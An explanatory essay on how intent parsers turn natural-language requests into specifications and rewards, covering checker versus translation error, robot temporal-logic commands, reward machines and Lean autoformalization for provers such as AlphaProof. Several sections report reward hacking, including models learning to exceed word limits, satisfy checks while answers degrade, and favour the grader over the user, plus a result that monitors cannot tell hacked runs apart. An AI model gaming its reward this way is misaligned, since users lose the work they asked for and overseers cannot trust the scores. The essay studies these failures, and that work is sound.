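# How intent parsers define what a model is trained to do

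## What an intent parser is and when its errors change the objective

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the policy, by scoring its actions. The policy is a rule, now usually a neural network, that takes in a situation and outputs an action. Other software gives each action a numerical score, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that later actions get more reward. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives the example of a program that crosses a grid towards a goal square and receives −1 for every step. The total reward is the negative of the route's length, so the policy with the highest total takes the shortest route. The designer specifies the task only through the reward, without programming the route.

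When the policy is a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a response. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check of the response. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name to Tülu 3, a published recipe for training language models, and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In the usual version, the policy writes several responses to one prompt and the checker marks each 1 or 0. The update then makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

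For a mathematics problem, the check compares the final answer with an answer key, and for a programming problem, it runs the code against tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) identifies the key advantage of this approach as avoiding reward-model error, since the score doesn't come from a learned, fallible model of human preferences. This is true when someone has already written a correct key or correct tests, but most requests come with neither. If a traveller asks for the cheapest flight arriving before noon, something has to turn that request into a condition a program can evaluate before any program can check an answer.

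An intent parser is a module that turns a plain-language request from a user or dataset into a specification, which may be a logical formula, a test, a checking program or a list of criteria. The policy reads the request and produces an output. A checker then decides whether the output meets the specification, and its verdict becomes the reward.

*Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision*, by Williams, Gopalan and colleagues, describes a parser for a robot that moves among rooms and furniture. The parser turns "go to the chair" into a formula that is true when the robot is near the red chair. The reward is 1 in any state where the formula is true and 0 elsewhere, and a planner searches for actions that reach a state with reward 1.

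The module has a different name in each field. Robotics and linguistics call it a semantic parser. Researchers who translate mathematics into a formal language such as Lean call it an autoformalizer, and those who train models on open-ended questions use a rubric generator, which writes a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. For software, Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) uses its title phrase to mean turning informal intent into anything from a few tests to a full logical specification. Lahiri distinguishes this from autoformalization by arguing that a mathematical text is complete, while a programmer's prompt is incomplete from the start. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a variant in which a language model translates a description of the desired behaviour directly into reward function code.

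### Reward models and judges

Two neighbouring arrangements also take in a request and put out a score, and neither contains an intent parser.

With a learned reward model, there is no separate specification. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018) notes that rewarding a program for following instructions normally requires a full interpreter of the instruction language. Where nobody can conveniently write one, the paper trains a network on instructions paired with examples of the finished result and uses the network's output as the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also proposes conditioning reward models on instructions. Such a model takes in the instruction and outputs a number, and the only record of how the system understood the instruction is in the network's weights.

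A language model that receives a request and a response and returns a score out of ten is in the same position. The confusion arises because training on rubrics also uses a language model as judge, in place of the rule-based checker, as *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. In that setup, the judge is the checker and the rubric is the specification. Anyone can read the rubric before training begins and notice that a line is missing, which isn't possible when there is only a score.

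Some systems are borderline cases of intent parsing. In EARS, the method introduced in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), a language model reads a written objective and labels which of two behaviours serves it better. EARS then derives a reward function from the labels. The paper compares this with prompting a language model to write the reward function directly, which is the simplest form of intent parsing. EARS produced better-aligned reward functions in nearly all settings, though it needed far more calls to the language model. So a parser is not always the most accurate way to turn words into a reward, but it does produce a document that people can inspect.

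### Checker error and translation error

Write x for the request, T for the parser and s = T(x) for the specification. An output y earns the reward r = C(s, y), where C is the checker. Two more symbols describe the facts against which the reward can go wrong. Let M(s, y) be 1 if y really meets the specification as written and 0 if it does not, and let U(y) be 1 if y is what the author of the request wants and 0 otherwise. The gap between reward and intent then splits into two terms:

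r − U(y) = (C(s, y) − M(s, y)) + (M(s, y) − U(y))

The term C(s, y) − M(s, y) is checker error, a wrong verdict on whether the output meets the specification as written. The term M(s, y) − U(y) is translation error, a difference between what the specification requires and what its author intended. If their sum is +1, the result is a false positive, meaning that an output that fails the intent gets credit. If it is −1, the result is a false negative.

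Pure checker errors can have mundane causes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of the software that marks mathematical answers, found that most of the mistakes came from a trailing full stop or line break, which no reasonable specification treats as meaningful. For one configuration, Gupta and Joshi attributed 93% of the mistakes to whitespace and punctuation.

If a parser mistranslates an instruction, the result can be wrong even when the checker works correctly. Early versions of the parser that Williams and colleagues built often confused "in" with "near", because "go to" means getting inside a room but getting beside a chair. If the parser chooses "near" for a room, the checker will confirm that the robot is next to the room, even though the instruction was to go inside. Leaving part of the intent out of the specification is also a translation error.

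The two errors need different fixes. Gupta and Joshi point out that a better judge removes wrong verdicts but doesn't fix a badly written rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calling the two errors verifier failure and rubric-design limitations.

Sometimes the problem arises before the parser runs, because the request does not express what its author wants. Lahiri gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the answer is 1, 2, 3, 4 if the author wants to keep one copy of each number, and 1, 3, 4 if the author wants to remove every number that repeats. *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists incompleteness and ambiguity among the persistent difficulties of using instructions to reward a program.

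Williams and colleagues provide a rough measure of how common the problem is. They showed paid volunteers pictures of a scene before and after a task and asked for a command that would produce the change, so they knew the intended task in advance. They discarded 174 of the 2,211 commands, about 8%, as wrong, vague or true of only the first pair of pictures, and even a parser that translated those 174 perfectly would have produced the wrong goal.

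If M(x, y) stands for whether y meets the request on a plain reading, the translation error divides again:

M(s, y) − U(y) = (M(s, y) − M(x, y)) + (M(x, y) − U(y))

A specification that means the same as the request brings M(s, y) − M(x, y) to zero and leaves M(x, y) − U(y) unchanged. In practice, the two differences are harder to separate. For example, "remove duplicates" has two plain readings, so M(x, y) has no single value, and whether to blame the parser or the person who wrote the request is a matter of judgment. Lahiri observes that only the user can certify a specification as correct, which is a reason to count both differences as translation error and to measure that error from the user's intent.

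### A flight request with one condition missing

Suppose the traveller requests the cheapest flight arriving before noon, and there are three flights. One costs 90 and arrives at 14:00, one costs 120 and arrives at 11:00, and one costs 200 and arrives at 10:00. The traveller wants the flight that costs 120. The parser drops "before noon" and writes a specification for the cheapest flight. The checker compares the prices correctly and gives a reward of 1 for the flight that costs 90 and 0 for the others.

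Checker error is zero throughout. Translation error is +1 for the flight at 90 and −1 for the flight at 120, so a single omission has produced both a false positive and a false negative. This happens because the traveller asked for the cheapest flight, and once the late flight is allowed, the right answer is no longer the cheapest. If the traveller had asked for any flight under 150 arriving before noon, the same omission would only have let the flight at 90 pass alongside the one at 120. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the general form of this one-sided case, in which failing a necessary check is good evidence that an output is invalid, but passing every check does not certify that it is valid.

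A very simple optimiser for the faulty specification could draw at random from the three flights n times, with repetition, and keep the cheapest flight drawn. It misses the flight at 90 only if every draw misses it, which happens with probability (2/3)^n, so increasing n makes it a better optimiser.

| Draws (n) | Picks 90, arrives 14:00 | Picks 120, arrives 11:00 | Picks 200, arrives 10:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
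| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 86.8% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 98.3% | 1.7% | under 0.1% |

With a single draw, the traveller gets the right flight one time in three, by luck, and with ten draws almost never. The search itself works correctly, since under a faithful specification the same optimiser would pick the flight at 120 exactly as often as the table shows it picking the flight at 90. A trained policy behaves the same way. Its average reward equals the probability that it picks the flight at 90, so a policy with an average reward of 0.99 picks the right flight at most 1% of the time.

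This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward while doing worse at what was intended. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives a more exact definition from Skalse and colleagues, in which a stand-in reward is hackable if one policy can have a higher expected stand-in reward than another but a lower expected true reward. The one-draw and ten-draw policies in the table are such a pair. This example doesn't require the cunning that the word "hacking" suggests.

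Not every translation error changes the objective. If the flight at 90 landed at 09:00, the parser could drop "before noon" and the traveller would lose nothing. An error matters when it changes how the reward ranks the available outputs. Knox defines a perfectly aligned reward function as one that ranks outcomes the same way as the person with a stake in them. A traveller with an appointment at noon ranks the flight at 120 first, the one at 200 second and the one at 90 last. A reward that rises as the price falls ranks them 90, 120, 200, which reverses two of the three pairs. Experts who write rewards by hand make the same kind of mistake. Knox examined nine published reward functions for self-driving cars, and seven gave a higher total to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that stays parked.

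In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters which rule is missing. They deleted one rule at a time from small rule lists that allow or block an action, and checked the decisions across 124,416 possible situations. Removing the most important rule changed the decision in 10.1% of situations, and removing the least important changed it in 2.3%. Counting the missing rules would treat these two deletions as equal.

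### When the parser defines the objective

In a set-up like the traveller's, the parser defines the objective. Training maximises the average of C(T(x), y) over requests and outputs, and that expression does not contain the intent U. If the traveller wanted something different but the sentence and the parser stayed the same, every reward would be the same too.

Moya and colleagues prove a strong form of this for RLVR. Training maximises the probability that the checker accepts an output, and accepted outputs count the same whether they are correct or fail the task. The complete training record includes every prompt, response, verdict and gradient. If it contains no other information about correctness, its distribution is the same whichever accepted outputs are the bad ones, so no monitor that works from the record alone can distinguish a clean run from a hacked one. Their proof assumes that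 the checker accepts every correct output, which the flight example violates, but the point about the objective does not depend on that assumption. Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion from the update rule, which amplifies whatever the checker accepts.

The thesis needs three conditions, and real systems often bend one of them.

The reward has to depend on the request only through s. In the rubric training that Mahmoud and colleagues study, the judge receives the original prompt along with the rubric. A judge that can see "before noon" might mark down a late flight even if no criterion mentions arrival times. But the grading instructions ask only for a verdict on each criterion, so the prompt probably has little direct effect on the reward. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, analyse a system where the prompt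 has no such effect. Its checking programs receive the response and a formal constraint, such as a required count of numbers, but not the question that the response should answer.

A parser's errors change the objective only if no other term in the reward makes up for the lost intent. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proposes a separate reward for following instructions, to break ties between policies that score equally on the main reward. Yoon and colleagues add a bonus for responses that are reasonably likely under the untrained model given the question alone. Many RLVR objectives already include a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which restores a little of the intent because the starting model takes the request as input. At its usual strength, this penalty corrects little, and the runs in which Yoon and colleagues saw answers get worse included one.

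Finally, the parser has to stay fixed during training. Some rubric systems rewrite their criteria during training as new failures appear, which changes the objective. Between runs, revision is normal. In Knox's survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Over a whole project, the objective therefore depends partly on whoever examines the trained policy and decides that the parser needs repair.

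### The policy also reads the request

The main objection is that all this is true but doesn't matter much. The policy receives the traveller's sentence, and a language model can already interpret "before noon" when the training starts, so it may generalise towards the intent despite a faulty reward. This objection concerns the behaviour that training produces and does not dispute the claim about the objective.

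Some arithmetic shows when this argument holds. Suppose every request in a training set resembles the traveller's and the parser drops the arrival condition from a share f of them. A policy that always honours the condition earns an average reward of 1 − f, and one that always ignores it earns f. If f is below one half and the wording doesn't reveal which requests will lose the condition, honouring it earns more. Now suppose the parser drops "before noon" but keeps "before 12:00". A policy can then earn the full reward every time by ignoring the first phrase and honouring the second. This fits the finding in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) that the pattern of a checker's errors matters more than their overall rate.

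Experiments so far offer limited support for the objection. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) told three models to stay within a word limit, rewarded them for exceeding it, and found that all three learned to exceed it every time. That reward contradicted the request on every prompt, which is a more severe mismatch than a parser with occasional errors would produce.

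The runs by Yoon and colleagues are closer to a plain omission. The policy received both the question and the formal constraints, but the reward covered only the constraints. Averaged over five model set-ups, the share of constraints satisfied rose from 27% to 45%, while a language-model judge's rating of the answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a ten-point scale. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) reports the same pattern in a company's in-house model, whose responses became short and uninformative as its reward rose. In both cases, the answers got worse even though the model had the request. Opinion is divided on how training treats false positives. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one account in which RLVR is robust to them and any hacking comes from the base model, and another in which training amplifies hacking.

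An experiment on omissions could settle more of this by training two copies of a model on the same requests, one with faithful specifications and one with a known condition missing from a chosen share of them. It would then test both copies on new requests where following the faulty specification and following the words lead to different answers. If the second copy still picked the flight at 120, the objection would hold. If it ignored only arrival times, it would have learned the parser's particular mistake. If it also ignored conditions that the parser had always translated correctly, such as a limit on stopovers, that would suggest a general habit of satisfying the checker.

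Some of the experimental tools already exist. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) contains programming tasks whose tests conflict with the written description, so a model can pass only by violating the description. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives models different beliefs about what the grader favours and what the user or developer favours, and measures which belief changes their behaviour. The tendency to follow the grader was small in unmodified models and much larger in models trained on reward hacks, even though the test never mentioned the hacks they had learned. However, those models had practised deliberate exploits, and it is still unknown whether training on mistranslated requests would have the same effect.

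## Robot commands translated into logical formulas

Around 2017, Williams and colleagues built an early intent parser that supplies a reward. Their semantic parser translates commands into formulas in lambda calculus, a notation for building large functions out of small ones. The word "block" stands for a function that returns true if an object is a block, and "green block" joins two such functions with "and". "The" stands for a function that finds the object fitting a description, and "biggest" for one that picks the largest object. The functions for "in" and "near" test how two objects are positioned relative to each other. A grammar pairs each word with its function and supplies rules for combining the functions. These rules usually allow several formulas for one sentence, so the parser picks the one that scores highest under learned weights.

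### Training a parser without annotated formulas

Earlier parsers of this kind learned from commands that people had paired with finished reward functions, which required an expert's time for every command. To avoid this, Williams and colleagues used training examples that each consist of a command and three pairs of states, showing the world before and after the task. A candidate formula passes if it is false in all three "before" states and true in all three "after" states. The learning algorithm raises the weights behind formulas that pass and lowers the weights behind those that fail. It starts from a small dictionary, generates candidate meanings for new words, and discards those that never lead to a passing formula.

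This is weak supervision, because the data include the result of a correct interpretation but not the interpretation itself. Training on 50 commands took 87 seconds, compared with about 13 hours for a version that ran a planner on each candidate formula.

A wrong formula can pass this test. Suppose the command is "go near the block", and in the example the block is in the blue room. The formula "the robot is in the blue room" is false before the robot moves and true afterward, so the algorithm accepts it and learns to associate "block" with blue rooms. More examples make this less likely. If the robot always starts outside the blue room and the block is equally often in each of three rooms, the wrong formula has a 1 in 3 chance of passing on one pair of before-and-after states, and a 1 in 27 chance of passing on three pairs.

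The parser's F1 score, which combines precision with coverage, rose with the number of pairs of states per command, from 0.71 with one pair to 0.75 with two and 0.82 with three. It was 0.64 when Williams and colleagues left the wrong and vague commands in the data, partly because the parser was then tested on bad commands too.

Even 0.82 may overstate the parser's accuracy, because the test applies the same before-and-after check to new commands. A formula that gives the right result in the three test layouts counts as correct, whatever it means. Williams and colleagues found that after they fixed the parser's confusion between "in" and "near", the robot behaved correctly on commands such as "go to the room that the chair is in", but the formulas misrepresented the sentences. A policy trained on a formula like "in the blue room" would appear to work until someone moved the block.

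Even the best available formula can leave out part of what a command means. Williams and colleagues told a real robot to "get to the right of the block" and expected it to drive around the block. Moving the block to the robot's left was more efficient, so the planner chose that instead. The formula was true at the end, as the reward required. People who give this command assume that the block stays where it is, but the parser's logical language had no way to mark an object as stationary. This solution came from the planner and not from training, but any optimiser would have found it.

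### Formulas about time

A reward for reaching an end state can't express "walk carefully along the river", where the route matters. For that, roboticists mostly use linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes a whole sequence of steps, called a trace. Its basic parts are simple facts, such as *lab*, which is true whenever the robot is in the lab. Besides the usual "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→), three operators are enough here:

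- F p: p is true now or at some later step.
- G p: p is true now and at every later step.
- p U q ("p until q"): q is true at some step, and p is true at every step before it.

Weak supervision also works for these formulas, with some additions. In *Learning a natural-language to LTL executable semantic parser for grounded robotics*, Wang, Ross and colleagues (2020) trained a parser on commands paired with recordings of a simulated agent carrying them out. A formula scores zero if it rules out any of the recordings. Otherwise, its score depends on how likely a planner following the formula would be to take the recorded actions. This lowers the score of formulas that are too general. For example, if the agent fetched a pear and carried it to a tree, "eventually at the tree" permits the recording but scores low because a planner with only that goal would rarely fetch the pear.

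Another part of the network is trained to rebuild the original sentence, to reduce the information the parser loses. It rebuilds the sentence from the network's internal encoding rather than from the formula, so the formula can still omit a condition.

The agent carried out about 80% of commands correctly. On machine-generated sentences, a parser that had seen the true formulas reached 95%. As with the 2017 parser, success means the agent behaved correctly, which is a looser test than checking the formula. The formulas available to Wang and colleagues had no "not", so a command to stay out of somewhere could not be translated exactly.

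A small mistake in an LTL formula can change what a robot learns. The command "visit the lab, then the office" is faithfully translated as F(lab ∧ F office), which means that the robot is in the lab at some step and in the office at that step or later. A parser might instead write F lab ∧ F office, which only requires both visits, in either order. The trace *lab, office* satisfies both formulas, but *office, lab* satisfies only the faulty one.

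Whether the mistake matters depends on where the robot starts. Suppose the rooms lie along a line, with the office 2 steps to the right of the robot and the lab 6 steps to the left. Going to the lab first takes 6 + 8 = 14 steps, and going to the office first takes 2 + 8 = 10. If the reward for finishing starts at 1 and shrinks by 5% with each step, the reward under the faulty formula is 0.49 for the requested order and 0.60 for the reverse, so training teaches the robot to go to the office first. If the robot starts next to the lab, the best route is the same under both formulas, and nobody notices the mistake.

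The faithful formula still allows the robot to visit the office before the lab, because the trace *office, lab, office* satisfies it. The early visit is harmless if the robot is carrying a sample from the lab to the office, but if the robot has to be disinfected in the lab before it enters the office, the formula also needs ¬office U lab. The nested form is still a standard translation, and *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) uses it for "visit street 5, then house 4".

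Translating "Stay out of the corridor until the door is open" word for word as ¬corridor U open introduces a less obvious error. By the definition of U, the formula is false if the door never opens, even if the robot never enters the corridor. Logicians call this operator the strong until. The weak until, written W, doesn't require the door to open, since p W q is true if either p U q is true or p stays true forever.

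| What happens | ¬corridor U open | ¬corridor W open |
|---|---|---|
| The robot waits in the lab and the door never opens | false | true |
| The robot waits in the lab and someone opens the door | true | true |
| The robot gets the door opened | true | true |
| The robot enters the corridor while the door is shut | false | false |

Someone who gives this command probably wants a restriction, and a robot that waits forever complies with it. The strong until gives that robot no reward. If the door might stay shut, the robot therefore has an incentive to get it opened, perhaps by setting off a fire alarm that releases the lock. The weak until can also be the wrong choice. For "search the rooms until you find the keys", it gives full reward to a robot that searches forever without finding them.

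Researchers' translations often take the strong reading of "until", which requires the awaited event to happen. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for writing LTL formulas. One of its examples begins with "globally" and forbids two grants, g0 and g1, from holding together "until it is allowed". The tool translates this as G(¬(g0 ∧ g1) U a), which the paper counts as correct. Taken literally, the formula requires permission to arrive again and again forever. Schön and colleagues also use a strong until to translate an instruction to stay out of a parking lot "until you reach house 4", so the vehicle must reach house 4. That may be what the driver means. But when a benchmark's reference formula uses the strong reading, a translator that does the same is scored as correct even for users who did not mean that the event must happen.

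### Reward machines

An LTL formula is true or false of a whole trace, while reinforcement learning gives reward at each step. A reward machine connects the two. It consists of a few states joined by arrows, each labelled with a condition and a reward. At every step, the machine follows the arrow whose condition is true. For "visit the lab, then the office", an arrow labelled *lab* with reward 0 leads from the starting state to a second state, and an arrow labelled *office* with reward 1 leads from there to the end. The current state records whether the lab has been visited, so entering the office gives a reward of 1 only after that visit. The policy receives this state along with its observations of the world.

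Reward machines can also express the corridor command simply. The designer assigns a reward of −1 to entering the corridor while the door is shut and no reward to the door's opening. A robot that waits then receives the same reward as one that gets the door opened.

Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, trained agents on reward machines in two simulated worlds, a grid of coloured shapes and a robot arm with drawers and boxes. The agent first learns from labelled recordings to recognise simple facts, such as whether it is on a red object. It then calculates its own reward by running the reward machine on the facts it recognises. Mistaking a blue object for a red one is a checker error.

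Li and colleagues tested whether two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, could write the machines from English descriptions of four grid tasks. Each model had five attempts per task, and the researchers judged every machine by hand.

| Task | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a red, a green and a blue triangle in that order | 100% | 100% |
| Repeat that sequence as often as possible | 100% | 100% |
| Reach all six objects, reds before blues before greens | 0% | 100% |
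| Reach three colours in order and avoid triangles | 100% | 100% |

The six-object task needs a much larger machine than the others, with 10 states and 18 arrows in the researchers' version. Each of GPT-4o's five attempts got one arrow wrong. If the faulty arrow were the one that ends the episode when the agent touches a blue object too early, a trained policy could ignore that rule and take the shortest tour.

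Li and colleagues trained the agents on machines they had written by hand. On the six-object task, the agents earned an average of 0.94 out of a possible 1. Since o3's machines had the same structure as the handwritten ones, agents trained on them should do equally well on these tasks. For comparison, the researchers trained a network to predict the rewards directly, without a machine. In the robot-arm world, a policy trained on its predictions collected high predicted rewards but almost no real ones.

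o3's perfect score says little about ordinary requests. The descriptions state how much reward to give, when the episode ends and what happens if the agent breaks the order. A person would more likely say "visit everything, reds first, then blues", and the model would have to fill in the rest. The test measures how well a model can convert a complete description into a machine, which is only part of what an intent parser has to do.

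### Well-formed and faithful translations

Language models now rarely make grammatical mistakes in a formal language, so most translation errors are valid formulas that mean the wrong thing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck for this reason. A program that checks a plan against the wrong formula can approve it even if it doesn't follow the command, and in training the model would be rewarded for that plan.

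The main evidence comes from PDDL, the planning domain definition language, in which a problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. In the reported results, 96.1% of a model's translations into PDDL were grammatical, but only 24.8% to 34.2% were correct. The certainty of the correctness figure was rated "very low" because it rests on a single benchmark.

The benchmark comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). Two files can look different and pose the same problem, so the benchmark's algorithm turns each file into a graph, fills in the facts that the goal implies, and checks whether the graphs match. GPT-4o wrote a readable file 96.1% of the time, a file with a solution 94.4% of the time and a correct file 24.8% of the time. The 34.2% is the score of a different model, Google's Gemma 2 27B after extra training on the task. The range in the review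 is therefore two models' scores from 2024, not a margin of uncertainty.

Taken at face value, the figures mean that about 70% of GPT-4o's files would have given a planner the wrong problem. These errors probably matter less for rewards. Many came from models adding object types to planning domains that have none, and scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored types. An unnecessary type label need not change which end states satisfy the goal. The test also requires a correct description of the starting state, which a robot in training gets from its environment. However, the researchers generated their sentences from templates, so the sentences have little of the vagueness of real requests.

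Cosler and colleagues asked five experts for sentences that would be hard to translate into LTL and got 36. Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, translated 16 of them (44.4%) correctly on its own. Their tool shows which part of the formula came from which part of the sentence, and after people corrected these parts in up to three rounds, the total rose to 31 (86.1%).

The 86.1% is close to a best case because the people making the corrections knew what each expert had meant and could read LTL well enough to see where a fragment was wrong. The sample is also small and its sentences were deliberately difficult, at least nine of them ambiguous, so the 44.4% is weak evidence of performance on everyday commands.

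Some of the tool's mistranslations would be harmful if used as rewards. For example, it translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as G(a ∧ b) instead of G(a → b). Suppose a is "the alarm is sounding" and b is "the robot is standing still". The correct formula requires the robot to stand still whenever the alarm is sounding. The wrong one is true only if the alarm is sounding and the robot is standing still at every step, so it would reward the robot for keeping the alarm on.

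By late 2026, translators could guarantee grammatically valid formulas. Schön and colleagues replaced text generation with multiple-choice questions, such as whether the instruction names a place to avoid and which place it is. In the simpler of their two designs, a fixed program assembles the answers into a formula, so every output is valid. When the questions can't express an instruction, the translator still returns a valid formula, but the wrong one. Accuracy depends on training. On one set of instructions for a mining rover, the translator made 3.6 times fewer errors than the best fine-tuned language model in the comparison. It is small enough to run on a robot's own computer.

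The highest recent translation accuracy for a robot system comes from *TESS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a planner for household tasks in simulation. TESS does not train a policy on its translations. A language model turns each instruction into a list of conditions, such as a mug being on a table, and a search algorithm looks for actions that make them all true. GPT-4.1, already an old model when the paper appeared, got the conditions right 96.0% of the time. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, was right 89.1% of the time after fine-tuning.

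The 24.8% and 96.0% results are for different problems, so the difference between them does not measure two years of progress. TESS needs only the goal, not the starting state, and its goals are short lists built from 25 types of task. Xu and colleagues also leave out instructions with temporal constraints, which make the lab and corridor commands difficult.

Unlike the other studies, TESS measures how much mistranslations reduce task completion. When Xu and colleagues replaced the translated goals with the true ones, the share of tasks completed rose from 80.0% to 82.0% with GPT-4.1 and from 80.2% to 84.8% with Qwen3-8B. If every mistranslation by Qwen3-8B had turned a success into a failure, the difference would have been about 11 points instead of 4.6. More than half of its errors therefore seem to have done no harm, either because the plan still met the true goal or because the planner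 would have failed anyway.

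## Mathematical problems translated into Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and a small program inside it, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. An autoformalizer translates an English problem into a Lean statement, a prover searches for a proof, and the result of the kernel's check can serve as the reward. The kernel almost never makes a mistake, so nearly all errors come from the translation. In robotics, a wrong reward can come from either a bad formula or a sensor error, such as reading blue as red.

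### A statement and its proof

A Lean statement and its proof are separate pieces of code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show the difference. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post's Lean version makes this claim about all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so it is false, since a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 give 0 + 0 = 0. The statement still compiles because Lean requires only that a statement be well formed, but no proof of it could compile.

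Lean treats a statement as a type, in the programming sense, and a proof as an object of that type. The kernel mechanically checks that the object has the right type. Through carelessness or dishonesty, a proof can still contain a gap marked with the keyword "sorry" or an added axiom that assumes the result, but Lean can reveal both by listing every axiom the theorem depends on.

The kernel itself can have faults. Xena mentions a past soundness bug, a fault that could let through a proof of something false. For AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a tool called comparator, which takes the statement from a file the user trusts and checks the proof with several independently written kernels. The manual still lists a mistaken or misleading statement in the trusted file as a risk. Lean can check that a proof is valid,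 but not that the statement matches what its author intended.

Let x be the English problem, s the Lean statement and y the proof. The sign of the translation error M(s, y) − U(y) depends on whether the Lean statement is too strong or too weak. A version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero is too strong because it covers extra cases. Proving it would also prove the real theorem, but no such proof exists, so a prover gets no credit even for a correct proof of the real theorem. A version that fixes n at 3 is too weak. Mathematicians proved that case about two centuries before the full theorem, and a prover would get full credit for repeating their work. In both examples, Lean's kernel would correctly check the proof against the Lean statement.

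A statement can also look correct but mean the wrong thing because of a definition elsewhere. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a page of guidelines for people who believe they have a proof, warns that anyone can write a complicated formula and name it TheRiemannHypothesis. Lean also lets users redefine basic operations, so a line that reads like Fermat's Last Theorem may state something else.

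### Training on unfaithful statements

Some systems tolerate many mistranslations because they use the statements only for practice. The best-documented example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. It solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached a silver-medal score.

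A prover needs millions of problems to practise on, and people have written far fewer than that in Lean. Hubert and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to translate about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, roughly 80 versions of each. During training, a scheduler picks a statement and randomly assigns AlphaProof to prove or disprove it. AlphaProof searches for a sequence of proof steps and receives a reward of −1 for each step, so shorter proofs score higher. The network then learns only from the proofs and disproofs that Lean has accepted.

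Many of the 80 million statements are probably unfaithful. Lean experts examined one translation of each of 50 IMO problems and found that 60% were correct overall, but only 33% in combinatorics. Hubert and colleagues nevertheless argue that every statement is a useful exercise "regardless of its fidelity" to the original problem. For example, an attempt by AlphaProof to prove the Fermat statement with zero fails and has no effect on the network. If it tries to disprove the statement instead, the search finds the counterexample, the network learns correct reasoning about zero, and the scheduler retires the statement.

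This works because AlphaProof's input is the Lean statement, not the English problem, and training aims to make it good at proving or disproving whatever Lean statement it receives. The request is therefore the Lean statement s itself, so U(y) equals M(s, y) and the translation error is zero by definition. A mistranslation only changes which exercises are in the collection.

The choice of exercises matters a little. A collection full of statements with trivial counterexamples would teach AlphaProof only to find trivial counterexamples. The scheduler guards against this by favouring statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time, and by rarely returning to those it always proves or never solves. AlphaProof's results on problems translated by hand improved throughout training, so the mixture was good enough, although a fully faithful collection might have worked better.

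The argument fails when someone wants the answer to a particular problem. A mathematician who asked about Fermat's Last Theorem and received a verified disproof of a version that allows zero would have learned nothing about the theorem. For the 2024 IMO, experts therefore wrote the Lean statements of the five non-geometry problems by hand. For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof then trained on hundreds of thousands of machine-made variants, some simpler than the original and some more general. These variants were meant to differ from the original, so only the original's Lean statement had to be faithful to the problem.

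ByteDance's Seed-Prover makes less use of false statements than AlphaProof does. According to *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025), its reward is 1 for proving the formal statement and 0 otherwise, apart from a penalty for bad formatting. The policy can't earn the reward on a false statement, so attempting one wastes computing time, whereas AlphaProof would have gained a disproof. Training excludes problems that the policy already proves more than a quarter of the time, which also removes many mistranslations that are trivially true.

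Seed-Prover's prompts sometimes include hints or a proof in English alongside the Lean statement. If the two disagree, the reward depends only on the Lean statement, so the policy earns more reward by ignoring the English.

*Aristotle* (Harmonic, 2025) describes a third prover, which also trains on automatically translated statements. Where the data include a proof in English, an automated judge estimates whether Aristotle's Lean proof follows it, and the training set excludes proofs that don't. This filter probably also catches some mistranslated statements. If the English proof needs a page of number theory and the Lean proof takes one line, the Lean statement is probably easier than the original problem. However, the filter also discards correct proofs that take a new approach, and it cannot help with problems that have no English proof.

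Aristotle's search can try to prove the negation of any goal, which turned out to be a good way to find faulty statements. Given a few chapters of a real analysis textbook that the mathematician Terence Tao wrote in Lean, it produced counterexamples to four exercises that were false as written. Even an expert writing by hand makes such mistakes. However, this method only finds false statements. If an exercise is true but easier than its author intended, Aristotle will prove it.

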